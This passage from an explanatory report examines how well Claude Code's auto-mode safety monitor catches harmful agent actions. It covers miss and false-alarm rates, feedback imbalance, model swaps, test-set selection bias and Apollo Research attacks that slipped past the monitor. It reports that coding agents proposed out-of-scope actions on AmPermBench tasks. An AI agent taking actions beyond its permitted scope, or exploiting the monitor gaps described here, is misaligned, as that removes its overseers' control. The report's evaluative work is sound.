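On three benchmarks, this raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.82 to 0.96. When a random 20% of the reports were mislabeled, the score was still 0.92. The score of a rival method that also wrote general rules, but used them without checking their support, fell from 0.94 to 0.86.

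These simulations supply a report for every case that the guardrail gets wrong, which assumes that somebody notices every miss. Real users are more likely to report false alarms than misses. If users in the running example reported all 150 false alarms and a fifth of the 50 misses, the guardrail would receive 150 reports in favour of loosening its rules and 10 in favour of tightening them. Simulating random errors in the labels doesn't test for this imbalance.

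Users' settings give some evidence of whether they loosen or tighten controls. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands skip approval, and Anthropic says this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many were probably tired of manual prompts. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, so the figure doesn't measure how much users loosen auto mode.

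### New models and a new default

Developers often replace the models used for both the monitor and the agent, and either change can make old measurements misleading. Anthropic measured the 17% miss rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier. By November 2026, Yang and colleagues were testing a version in which Claude Sonnet 5 checked the actions of Claude Sonnet 5.5.

They also tried stronger models as monitors on the actions already recorded. With Claude Opus 5.5, misses in Claude Code fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. The model refused to answer in the second stage all 197 times, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict, so the drop doesn't show that the model judged actions better. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134. In Codex and Qwen Code, the stronger models missed slightly more than the old ones.

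Claude Code's monitor missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds of testing with the same model, so a small difference between two versions may be noise. Improvements can also introduce new errors. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode against Apollo Research's attacks, the monitor caught about half of the attacks it used to miss but let through about 2% of those it used to catch.

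A new agent changes the harms a monitor has to recognise. On the same 128 AmPermBench tasks, Claude Code's agent proposed 24 out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's proposed 35, and Codex's proposed 84.

Auto mode's wide use may also remove a source of independent cases. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the starting mode on every plan, and Anthropic uses it by default internally. Some of the original 52 actions came from employees who refused a prompt, but employees using auto mode no longer see most prompts and so can't refuse them. New cases will probably come mainly from actions that auto mode blocked, or that it allowed and somebody later flagged.

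The monitor's own verdict determines whether an action belongs to the passed group or the blocked group. If Anthropic expanded the original set of 52 with 48 harmful actions that auto mode had passed, the current classifier would miss nearly all of the new ones, and its measured miss rate would rise from 17% to about 57%. If the 48 added actions were instead harmful ones that auto mode had blocked, the measured rate would fall to about 9%, even though the monitor would be the same.
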